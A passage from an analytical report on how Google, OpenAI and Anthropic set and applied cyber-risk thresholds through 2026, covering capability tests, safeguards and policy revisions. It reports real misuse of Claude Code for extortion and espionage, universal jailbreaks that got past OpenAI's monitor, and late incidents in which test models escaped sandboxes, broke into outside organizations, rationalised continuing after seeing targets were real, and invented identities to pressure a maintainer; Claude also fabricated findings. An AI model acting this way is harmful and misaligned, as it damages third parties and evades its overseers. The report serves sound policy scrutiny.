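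Version 3.1 also lets Google skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the remaining risk. For this kind of launch, the exception makes it easier to get a model to defenders quickly, but it could also let a model past the CCL reach some outsiders before a full assessment. The body would still need a safety case if Google knew that the model had reached the CCL.

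### A working alarm or a moving line

Four alerts without a crossing could mean that the system works. An alert is supposed to go off early, and Gemini 3 Pro's jump from 6 to 11 hard challenges suggests that Google was right to expect fast progress. The company added safeguards while it still believed the danger was not close. It also developed the harder challenges before the old ones became useless, and counted the two doubtful successes against its own model.

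The alerts were not very accurate as predictions. Each one meant that a model might reach the CCL before the next assessment, but on three occasions the next model to set off the alert was still below it. Three misses in a row would have a probability of about 13 percent if such warnings came true half the time, and 51 percent if they came true one time in five. (Both figures treat the warnings as independent, which successive Gemini models are not.) So the alert was probably set cautiously, which is useful if false alarms do little harm.

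The less favorable interpretation is that Google keeps the CCL just ahead of its models and continues to monitor them, which makes the threshold little different from a watch list. Google rewrote the cyber CCL after Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Deep Think had set off the alert, and it has not published what test score would count as reaching the new version. When Gemini 3 Pro had solved nearly all the old challenges, the decisive evidence that it had not reached the CCL was its score of zero on a new set.

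The CBRN weapons alert shows that revising the framework can stop an alert from going off. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off that alert, and Google could not at first rule out that the model had reached the CCL. Later analysis satisfied the company that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alert under version 3.0, which Google described as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The newer model did better on some biology tests and about the same on a difficult virology test, so the change was clearly not due to a weaker model. The recalibration may well have been correct, and Google kept its safeguards in place. The cyber alert stayed on through the same revision, which counts somewhat against the suspicion that Google rewrote the framework to avoid setting off alerts.

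On the evidence up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the alert looks more useful than the CCL. The alert led to safeguards, whereas the CCL never held back a release and depends on a judgment about harm that outsiders can't easily check. Google could settle much of the doubt about its revision of the CCL by applying the old tenfold cost test to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, using the estimates its specialists have already made. This would show whether either model would have reached the CCL under the old wording.

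Dated response plans would also help by showing which safeguards Google added because of an alert and whether any launch had to wait for them. The clearest evidence would come from a model that completes most of the 13 simulated attacks. If the threshold works, Google should declare that the model has reached the CCL or that it can't rule this out. If Google instead introduced a third set of challenges and again reported only an alert, it would be hard to distinguish the CCL from a watch list. Google could make this test fairer by announcing now how many of the 13 attacks a model has to complete.

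## August 2025 to February 2026: reported intrusions and the first model treated as High

Google's alerts came from tests it ran on its own models. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic disclosed two campaigns in which hackers had used Claude against real organizations. It improved its detection of such attacks but did not add a cyber threshold. OpenAI already had one, and in February 2026 it treated a model as High under it for the first time, citing test results.

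### Extortion with a coding agent

Both campaigns relied on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can write software and run commands on a computer. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data and extort money. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead of locking the victims' files. Most ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

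Claude Code looked for vulnerable systems, helped a criminal break in, sorted the stolen records and studied victims' finances to suggest how much to demand from them. The criminal had told it that the work was authorized security testing. Anthropic concluded that one person with such a tool could have the impact of an entire criminal team.

The ransom demands were tiny by the standards of the safety frameworks. If all 17 organizations had faced demands of $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, about 0.004 percent of $200 billion, the low end of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Ransoms exclude much of the damage to victims, but one such criminal still could not have come close to that threshold. The case was more like part of a steady rise in ordinary crime, which a threshold for single disasters does not capture.

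### The espionage campaign

In mid-September, Anthropic detected a more ambitious operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, reports that the group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat put the number at four.

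The hackers built a framework that split each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude Code, so each task looked legitimate by itself. They also posed as employees of security firms. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Anthropic estimated that this took four to six decisions per campaign and that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work.

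Someone who has to do only 10 to 20 percent of the work can run five to ten times as many operations. This is roughly consistent with CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, in which Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. But people had to build the framework first, which Klein called the hardest part of the whole system.

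Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September left out the expert-built harness, and the hackers' framework shows how this limited the tests. The model may well have been unable to run most attacks by itself, but a well-funded group could build its own harness and have people handle the steps the model could not.

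### Doubts about the evidence

Many security specialists were unimpressed by the November report. Investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, but Anthropic published none. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without them defenders couldn't tell whether they were among the victims. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them.

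Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but she wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had intervened and how reliable the model's work had been. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. Sharing the indicators privately helps those partners protect themselves, but it doesn't let independent researchers check the 80 to 90 percent estimate.

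Anthropic's summary also initially overstated the attack's peak speed, giving it as thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, where they were likely to be detected, when they had private models of their own. She suggested that they may have wanted the publicity. To support the attribution to China, Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behavior of earlier Chinese groups, the choice of targets, and activity that followed office hours and stopped for a Chinese holiday. He had further evidence that he could not disclose. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogs hackers' methods, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus".

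The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic stood to gain from appearing vigilant about a serious danger, but it was also admitting that hackers had got past its safeguards. A possible motive to exaggerate also doesn't show which of its claims are false.

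Anthropic's claim that hackers used Claude Code to break into several organizations is credible, because the company could see how they used its service. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, repeated the main findings under oath in December, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). How much of the work the model did is less certain, because Graham was repeating Anthropic's own estimate. At the same hearing, Representative Josh Brecheen said such attacks needed "little to no human interaction", which went further than Anthropic's evidence.

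### What changed at Anthropic

After the extortion campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts involved, shared technical indicators with partners and began developing a classifier, an automated filter that flags this kind of activity. After the espionage campaign, it banned more accounts, notified the authorities and affected organizations, improved its cyber classifiers and started work on a system to detect autonomous attacks early. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and in each one the company disrupted the activity and strengthened its safeguards.

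Anthropic announced no change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in either disclosure. Yet the espionage campaign was close to the policy's watch-list entry, which gave a large, hard-to-detect intrusion as an example. But the entry's definition also required attacks to be destructive, and these hackers were stealing information.

The campaign fit even better with the informal "ASL-3" level that Anthropic had described in May 2025, which a model could reach by letting elite attackers run many more operations. Because that level was not binding, Anthropic could treat the campaign as a problem for its threat investigators, without having to decide whether Claude had reached the level and whether its safeguards were adequate. Banning accounts and improving filters was a sensible immediate response, but it did not settle what the company would require of its next model.

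In its November report, Anthropic asked why it should keep developing and releasing models that people could misuse in this way. It answered with the dual-use argument and added that its own investigators had used Claude extensively to analyze the campaign.

### OpenAI prepares for a High model

In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High for cyber but expected its models to cross the threshold soon. On December 10, it announced that it was planning and testing "as though each new model could reach 'High'". It pointed to its models' rapidly rising scores on capture-the-flag tests and did not mention the campaigns Anthropic had reported.

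Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the "forcing function" behind the warning was models' ability to work for extended periods, which made brute-force attacks possible. He also thought any defended network would catch such attacks "pretty easily".

OpenAI's December post described High more broadly than its framework, which emphasizes automation. In the post, a model could qualify if it could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. This description would clearly cover a model that made human hackers ten times as productive, the kind of help that Zach Stein-Perlman feared the framework would miss. But OpenAI did not adopt it as a rule, and in February it returned to the framework's definition.

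OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* also rated the company's next coding model below High. In January, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had said an upcoming Codex model would be the first to reach High.

### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

The first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits ‘high’ for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI wrote more cautiously in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule it out.

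OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills. It chose a test for each skill and set a "canary threshold", a score that serves as a warning. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three:

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting advanced flaws | Professional capture-the-flag challenges | About the same as its successor | About the same as its predecessor |
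| Working consistently | CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications | 87 percent | 90 percent |
| Running a whole attack | Cyber range with 15 scenarios | 8 solved | 12 solved |

OpenAI explained that GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough. If OpenAI based that judgment on CVE-Bench alone, the designation depended on a difference between the models of about three successes in 102 runs (34 challenges, three times each), which could easily be chance. The cyber range results are stronger evidence of progress. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex worked out on its own that it had to find and analyze a modified program, whereas earlier models had succeeded only when testers gave them crucial details.

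OpenAI treated passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High, because the simulated networks were easier than well-defended real ones. Irregular, the security firm that had also tested Claude, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86 percent of the firm's network-attack challenges but none of its more realistic multi-stage scenarios. The older GPT-5.2 Thinking did as well or better in all three of the firm's main categories, although it used different tools. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* called High a "conservative deployment posture". The designation was therefore a precaution, like Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

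### Safeguards that testers could still get around

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests and monitored conversations in two steps. A fast classifier flagged anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower model rated how dangerous it was. OpenAI could then send a request to a weaker model, warn the user, restrict the account or ban it.

The slower model caught 89 percent of the answers it should have flagged in a deliberately difficult set of examples, but only 24 percent of its flags were correct. OpenAI accepted false alarms, which burden honest users, in order to miss fewer dangerous exchanges.

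Outside testers also found universal jailbreaks, methods that get a system to break its rules on many different requests. One group spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor and found six complete ones. Britain's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. That jailbreak worked on 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries per request.

OpenAI still judged that it had sufficiently reduced the risk. It argued that jailbreaks were hard to find, that monitoring could catch people who used them, and that it could quickly fix any that became public. These arguments are reasonable when a criminal needs weeks of access, but weaker when a single answer is enough.

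### The first trusted access scheme

OpenAI launched its first program for vetted security workers alongside the model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explained that earlier restrictions on ambiguous requests had made honest security work harder.

Despite the program's name, anyone logged in to an account could use the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, subject to monitoring. People who frequently did high-risk work, such as testing a client's defenses or analyzing malware, had to verify their identity to keep using those abilities. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only tier. The program prohibited even vetted users from stealing data, deploying malware or testing systems without authorization. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work.

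The first High designation led OpenAI to add monitoring and identity checks to the model, but the company still sold it widely rather than limiting it to defenders.

### The Midas Project's allegation

Within days, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. The group also considered this a violation of California's Senate Bill 53, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The law, which took effect in January, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. Penalties could run into millions of dollars.

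The dispute was about safeguards against the model itself, which might deceive its developers or sabotage their research. OpenAI's framework requires such safeguards before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber ability. In the system card, OpenAI called this wording ambiguous and said it had meant the rule to apply only to models that could also act alone over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law.

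OpenAI's interpretation has some support in the text. In the passage in The Decoder, the framework says the danger of a model escaping its controls arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But that phrase is in the description of the risk, and the requirement has no such condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

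OpenAI's evidence about autonomy was also thin. It admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes and expert judgment. On the day of the release, it wrote that models could now work autonomously "for hours or even days", and US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex make progress after tens of hours. Working for that long doesn't prove that a model could carry out sabotage undetected. Still, OpenAI treated uncertainty about hacking ability as a reason for safeguards but accepted leaving them out despite uncertainty about autonomy.

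OpenAI was already monitoring its internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be enough for a formal report on internal safeguards. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The literal wording supports the Midas Project, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law.

### Did the intrusions influence OpenAI?

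Going by the dates, Anthropic's disclosures could have influenced OpenAI, which issued its December warning 27 days after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign. But OpenAI had introduced its cyber range in April 2025 and replaced its easier hacking puzzles in July, before Anthropic disclosed either campaign. OpenAI also described the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex as the result of a months-long effort.

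Each time, OpenAI's stated reasons concerned its models' abilities. It cited the trend in capabilities in November, the rise in scores in December, and the three canary thresholds in February. These reasons are enough to explain the designation. Even if nobody had ever misused Claude, GPT-5.3-Codex would have had the same test results, and OpenAI would still have had to decide whether to treat it as High.

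The intrusions could still have affected OpenAI's decision about what to do with inconclusive scores, because executives may have been more cautious after reading that hackers had automated most of a real campaign. OpenAI also consulted past incidents when it chose which skills to test, but it did not name them. It had its own evidence of misuse too. The Stack notes that OpenAI had reported in October that attackers were using its models to build basic malware components. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic's disclosures influenced OpenAI, though notes from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group might.

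Anthropic had direct evidence that attackers were using its models in real intrusions, and it improved its detection without adding a threshold. OpenAI had mainly test scores, but it applied High safeguards because an earlier rule tied them to such results. The companies differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that in these months an existing threshold did more to trigger formal safeguards than news of real attacks did.

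## 2026: Anthropic restricts its strongest cyber models without adding a cyber threshold

On February 24, 2026, nineteen days after OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber, Anthropic replaced its whole safety policy with version 3.0. The new version didn't add a cyber threshold, even though Anthropic had already disclosed two hacking campaigns that relied on Claude, and its models could solve most public hacking puzzles. That same day, Anthropic's staff got access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Six weeks later, the company announced that it would not release this model to the public, largely because it was so good at hacking.

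### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Under version 2.2, Anthropic could deploy a model that had crossed the weapons threshold only once the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. In February 2026 Anthropic gave several reasons for moving away from such rules. Its test results were often too ambiguous to convince other companies or governments that a model had become dangerous. The US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for more advanced models might also be impossible for one company to build. For example, RAND describes its highest grade of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but thought that would defeat their purpose.

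Behind these reasons was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet. It still divided its safeguards into those it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do and those it thinks the whole industry needs. The thresholds in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, are these:

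| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help to people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Extend the same protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst pathways | The same argument, extended to well-funded groups |
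| AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Describe the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in regular reports | A strong argument that the systems won't commit such sabotage |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, and systematic tests of Claude's behavior | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, company insiders and the AI systems themselves |

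None of the four rows is about cyber. The last comes closest because it mentions weapons development as one field in which fast research could be dangerous, and hacking tools might count as weapons. But for now Anthropic assesses only AI research under that row.

### What became of the cyber entry

Neither Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 nor the policy's change log explains why the company left cyber out. The change log describes the new version only as a comprehensive rewrite. Readers noticed the watch-list entry when it was new. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the 2024 version, quoted the company as saying that cyber operations "require significant investigation". The change log doesn't record an end to that investigation or any findings.

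Anthropic did not put cyber back in versions 3.1 to 3.4 of its policy, which it issued between April and July. In those versions it revised the threshold for automated research twice and the one for new weapons once. In mid-November, Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4 as the newest. Cyber had dropped out of the list of capabilities altogether, although the 2024 policy had suggested it might move from the watch list to a threshold. Anthropic continued to test for it.

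The most likely explanation is that Anthropic no longer considered hacking catastrophic enough for this policy. The company wants to keep the document focused on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most", and its footnote on severity sets a very high bar. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which deals with regulation, sets a much lower one, counting more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage as catastrophic. The White House estimated that the NotPetya cyberattack caused $10 billion in damage. A cyberattack could therefore easily count as catastrophic under the compliance framework but not under this policy. However, this explanation is inferred from the definitions, and Anthropic has not given it as its reason.

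### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic published the *System card* for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. The model solved all 35 Cybench puzzles in each of ten attempts, so that test could no longer measure improvement. CyberGym was more informative. In each of its 1,507 tasks, the model gets a general description of a known flaw in real open-source software and must reproduce the flaw. With one attempt per task, Mythos Preview scored 83 percent, compared with 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

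The gap was wider when the model had to exploit flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 had found bugs in Firefox 147 but produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned this into a test, giving each model five tries at each of 50 types of crash from that version. Mythos Preview reliably identified the most useful bugs, and nearly all its successes relied on the same two. When Anthropic removed those two, the model built exploits from others. The test left out Firefox's sandbox and several other defenses, and Mozilla had already patched the bugs, so success did not mean that the model could take over an up-to-date browser.

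But Anthropic also reported results on current software. With little human guidance, Mythos Preview found zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers, and it often turned the flaws it found into working exploits. In 2024, Anthropic had used finding new chains of zero-days as an example to explain its cyber entry. The model would probably also have met OpenAI's definition of High.

Outside testers got more mixed results from an early version. It was the first model to complete one of their private cyber ranges, and it finished a simulated attack on a corporate network that would have taken an expert more than ten hours. The testers concluded that it could attack at least small companies with weak security by itself. However, it failed on a range that simulated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox. The model was still improving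 when it reached the testers' cap on how much text it could process, so these failures don't establish the limit of its abilities.

### A decision made outside the policy

Anthropic offered the model only to partners in Project Glasswing, at first about fifty organizations, and only for cybersecurity work. This was the first time it had published a system card for a model without making the model generally available. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the decision to restrict access "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

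The assessment that the policy did require covered the four threats in the table and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. That part of the card contained no reason to hold the model back, and Anthropic's reason for doing so was in a separate chapter on cyber.

Readers disagreed about what the footnote implied. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said it meant the policy had "failed to gate this release". A commenter thought this was too pessimistic, arguing that the model posed a specific threat that called for a limited release, while the policy was about AI that becomes too powerful in general. That fairly describes the policy as it stood in 2026. But the first version, in 2023, had named cyber misuse as a possible catastrophe. The 2026 policy lacked a cyber threshold only because Anthropic had removed this danger from its thresholds.

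The policy did give Anthropic one duty that applied to Mythos Preview. If the company publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the risks. Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview on April 7. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, another LessWrong post, cited evidence that some partners had used the model well before then and argued that this early access counted as public deployment. Whether it did depends on what "publicly deploy" means, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

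### From fifty partners to three tiers of access

Anthropic sorted risky requests to Mythos Preview into three groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing a worm, which almost nobody needs for honest work
- high-risk dual uses, such as developing an exploit, which have some honest purposes but could do great damage
- ordinary dual uses, such as looking for flaws, which are usually honest

Anthropic monitored all three groups but blocked none, since the partners needed these abilities. For future generally available models, it planned to block the first group and most of the second.

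In June the company expanded Glasswing to about 200 partners (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Anthropic wrote that a general release had to wait for safeguards that were both strong and precise, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built.

Anthropic then released its next model in two forms. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and offered a small number of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the relevant safeguards. Blocking nearly a whole subject left less need to distinguish legitimate users from malicious ones, but it also blocked legitimate work. By October, Anthropic's general models were blocking "most cyber work", which seems to go further than its April plan to leave ordinary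 dual uses mostly alone.

Anthropic widened access for defenders in stages. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest patches. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. On October 6, it reorganized its schemes into one Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Users in higher tiers face fewer blocks but must pass stricter checks.

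The lowest tier, Defense Access, is for work such as watching for intrusions, responding to them and analyzing malware. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*, individuals can apply for it, including independent researchers and open-source maintainers. Testing a client's defenses by breaking in requires Red Team Access, which is open only to organizations. The highest tier is Specialized Access. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of the changes, adds that participants must let Anthropic retain their data. Those with Defense Access also have until December 15 to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, the reusable codes that let a program connect to the model.

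The tiers partly address the complaint that trusted access helps banks and leaves out volunteers. A volunteer needed an invitation to join Glasswing in April but could apply for a Mythos model in October. In its 2024 watch-list entry, Anthropic had promised only to consider tiered access and staged releases. It adopted both after removing the entry.

### Cyber in the Risk Report and the safety goals

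Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models every three to six months. The reports must cover at least the threats in the policy's table, so Anthropic can include criminals' use of its models for hacking but is not required to.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins its assessments with misaligned AI systems. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that its models might tamper with an organization's systems or decisions. The company cited recent incidents, including some in which Claude models had attacked real systems during tests. The rating rose because of the models' own conduct, not the help they might give to criminals. A developer has to address the first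 risk by confining and monitoring the model, whereas filters and identity checks are meant to stop dishonest customers.

SC Media also reports that Anthropic had built two successors to Mythos 5 and was using the stronger one heavily inside the company. Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos models applied to customers and did not stop its staff from using such models. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, requires safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model at its High level for cyber.

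A similar gap appears in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. One goal was to develop an internal method of finding ways around its filters as effectively as the hundreds of outsiders rewarded for doing so through its bug bounty program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on October 6, the day it launched the three tiers. But the goal concerned filters for chemical and biological weapons, so meeting it did not show outsiders how well the cyber filters worked, even though those filters now separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5 for most users.

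### How binding the restrictions were

The restrictions on Mythos models fail the first two tests of a binding threshold. Anthropic has not stated a level of hacking ability at which it would withhold a model, and its policy did not oblige it to respond to what it found. "Mythos-class" is the name of a group of products, so Anthropic could sell a future model with the same skills under another name and on other terms.

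The third test is whether the response holds back release, and Anthropic did more than most thresholds require. It kept Mythos Preview from the general public without having a cyber threshold, while OpenAI had a binding threshold and still sold GPT-5.3-Codex widely. The comparison is imperfect because Mythos Preview was a later model with stronger evidence of danger, but it shows that a developer can restrict a model without a rule that requires it.

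On the fourth test, Anthropic alone decides who may use a Mythos model and what the filters block. It can change either without the board approval and publication that any change to its Responsible Scaling Policy requires.

Adding a cyber threshold to the current policy would not have fixed all of this, because the remaining thresholds have also become weaker. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" for automated research. Anthropic based that determination on what it expected from future models. Reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to certain plans and to an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. It requires the company to delay a model only in special circumstances, chiefly when Anthropic has a clear lead or when all its close competitors can make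 strong arguments that their own models are safe.

Anthropic has committed to keeping its protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. A cyber row could have added a similar commitment for the filters and access checks on cyber use. Without one, these are a current practice that the company could quietly weaken.

### Whether Anthropic should have kept this discretion

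The best argument for discretion is that it worked. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff first got the model, even though it hadn't predicted what such a model could do. A rule written in 2024 or 2025 would probably have required something like ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic might have felt entitled to release the model once those were in place. Anthropic also changed the terms of access repeatedly between April and October as it learned what defenders needed. A detailed rule might have slowed these changes, and Anthropic says in its policy that specific lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid".

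This second point is less convincing than the first. Anthropic published five versions of its policy in less than five months, so it could have revised a cyber threshold quickly if the first attempt was wrong. The policy also no longer depends on lists of controls. It calls for a strong argument that users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that wording would work for hacking almost unchanged.

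The collective action problem does not explain the missing cyber threshold well either. Anthropic was reluctant to bind itself alone because rivals might carry on regardless, but it withheld Mythos Preview alone, even though rivals had not promised to do the same.

Anthropic had also used this discretion poorly, when it cut back its cyber tests of Claude Opus 4.1. One good decision in April 2026 does not show how the company will decide when a restriction costs it more, and by the autumn it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

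A restriction is hard to maintain because the company has to keep deciding not to lift it. Suppose, hypothetically, that each month there is a 5 percent chance that executives give in to commercial pressure and lift it too early. The chance that this happens at least once in a year is 46 percent. If the company adopts a rule that only the board can change, and only in public, and this cuts the monthly chance to 1 percent, the yearly chance falls to 11 percent. Even a weak rule can matter a good deal when executives face the same pressure every month.

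Customers, rivals and governments also can't plan around a decision with no stated conditions. In June Anthropic wrote that a general release needed "highly robust safeguards", but it did not say how many attempts at misuse a filter would have to stop. When Fable 5 appeared, outsiders had no published standard to compare it with.

Anthropic used its discretion again on November 30. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company postponed its newest model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The delay was costly for a company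 competing with OpenAI and Google, and its length again depended on whether Anthropic was satisfied with its own work.

Acting without a rule is justified partly because others may copy the example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that responsible practices spread because job candidates, and sometimes customers, favor the companies that adopt them. He calls Anthropic's latest voluntary measures first steps, "which we hope to formalize over time". Anthropic could model a cyber rule on its existing promise to delay AI that has passed the automated research threshold for as long as the company is clearly ahead and cannot show that the risk is contained. The same promise about hacking would have covered much of what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and would have lapsed once a rival caught up.

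## July to December 2026: models break into real systems and OpenAI declares a Critical capability

Between July 21 and August 4, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models had attacked real organizations or people during cyber tests. The models were running without the safeguards used in the public versions so that testers could measure their full ability. On August 7, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, might have reached Critical, the highest level in its framework.

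### Tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through a zero-day flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They also got into systems used by others outside OpenAI, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI had failed to act on two warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team noticed models reaching the open internet from their test environment. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents (models working by themselves with tools) that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop.

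OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for the same problem. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organizations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises in an environment run by the security firm Irregular. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did. Claude therefore mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The three models involved behaved differently once there were signs that a target was real:

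| Model | What it did | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took credentials from a company and reached several hundred rows of its live data | Recognized that the system was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company | Noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
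| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic was encouraged that its newest model had stopped, but warned that three uncontrolled cases could not establish a trend. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

AISI had deliberately given its models internet access, so they did not need to escape. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

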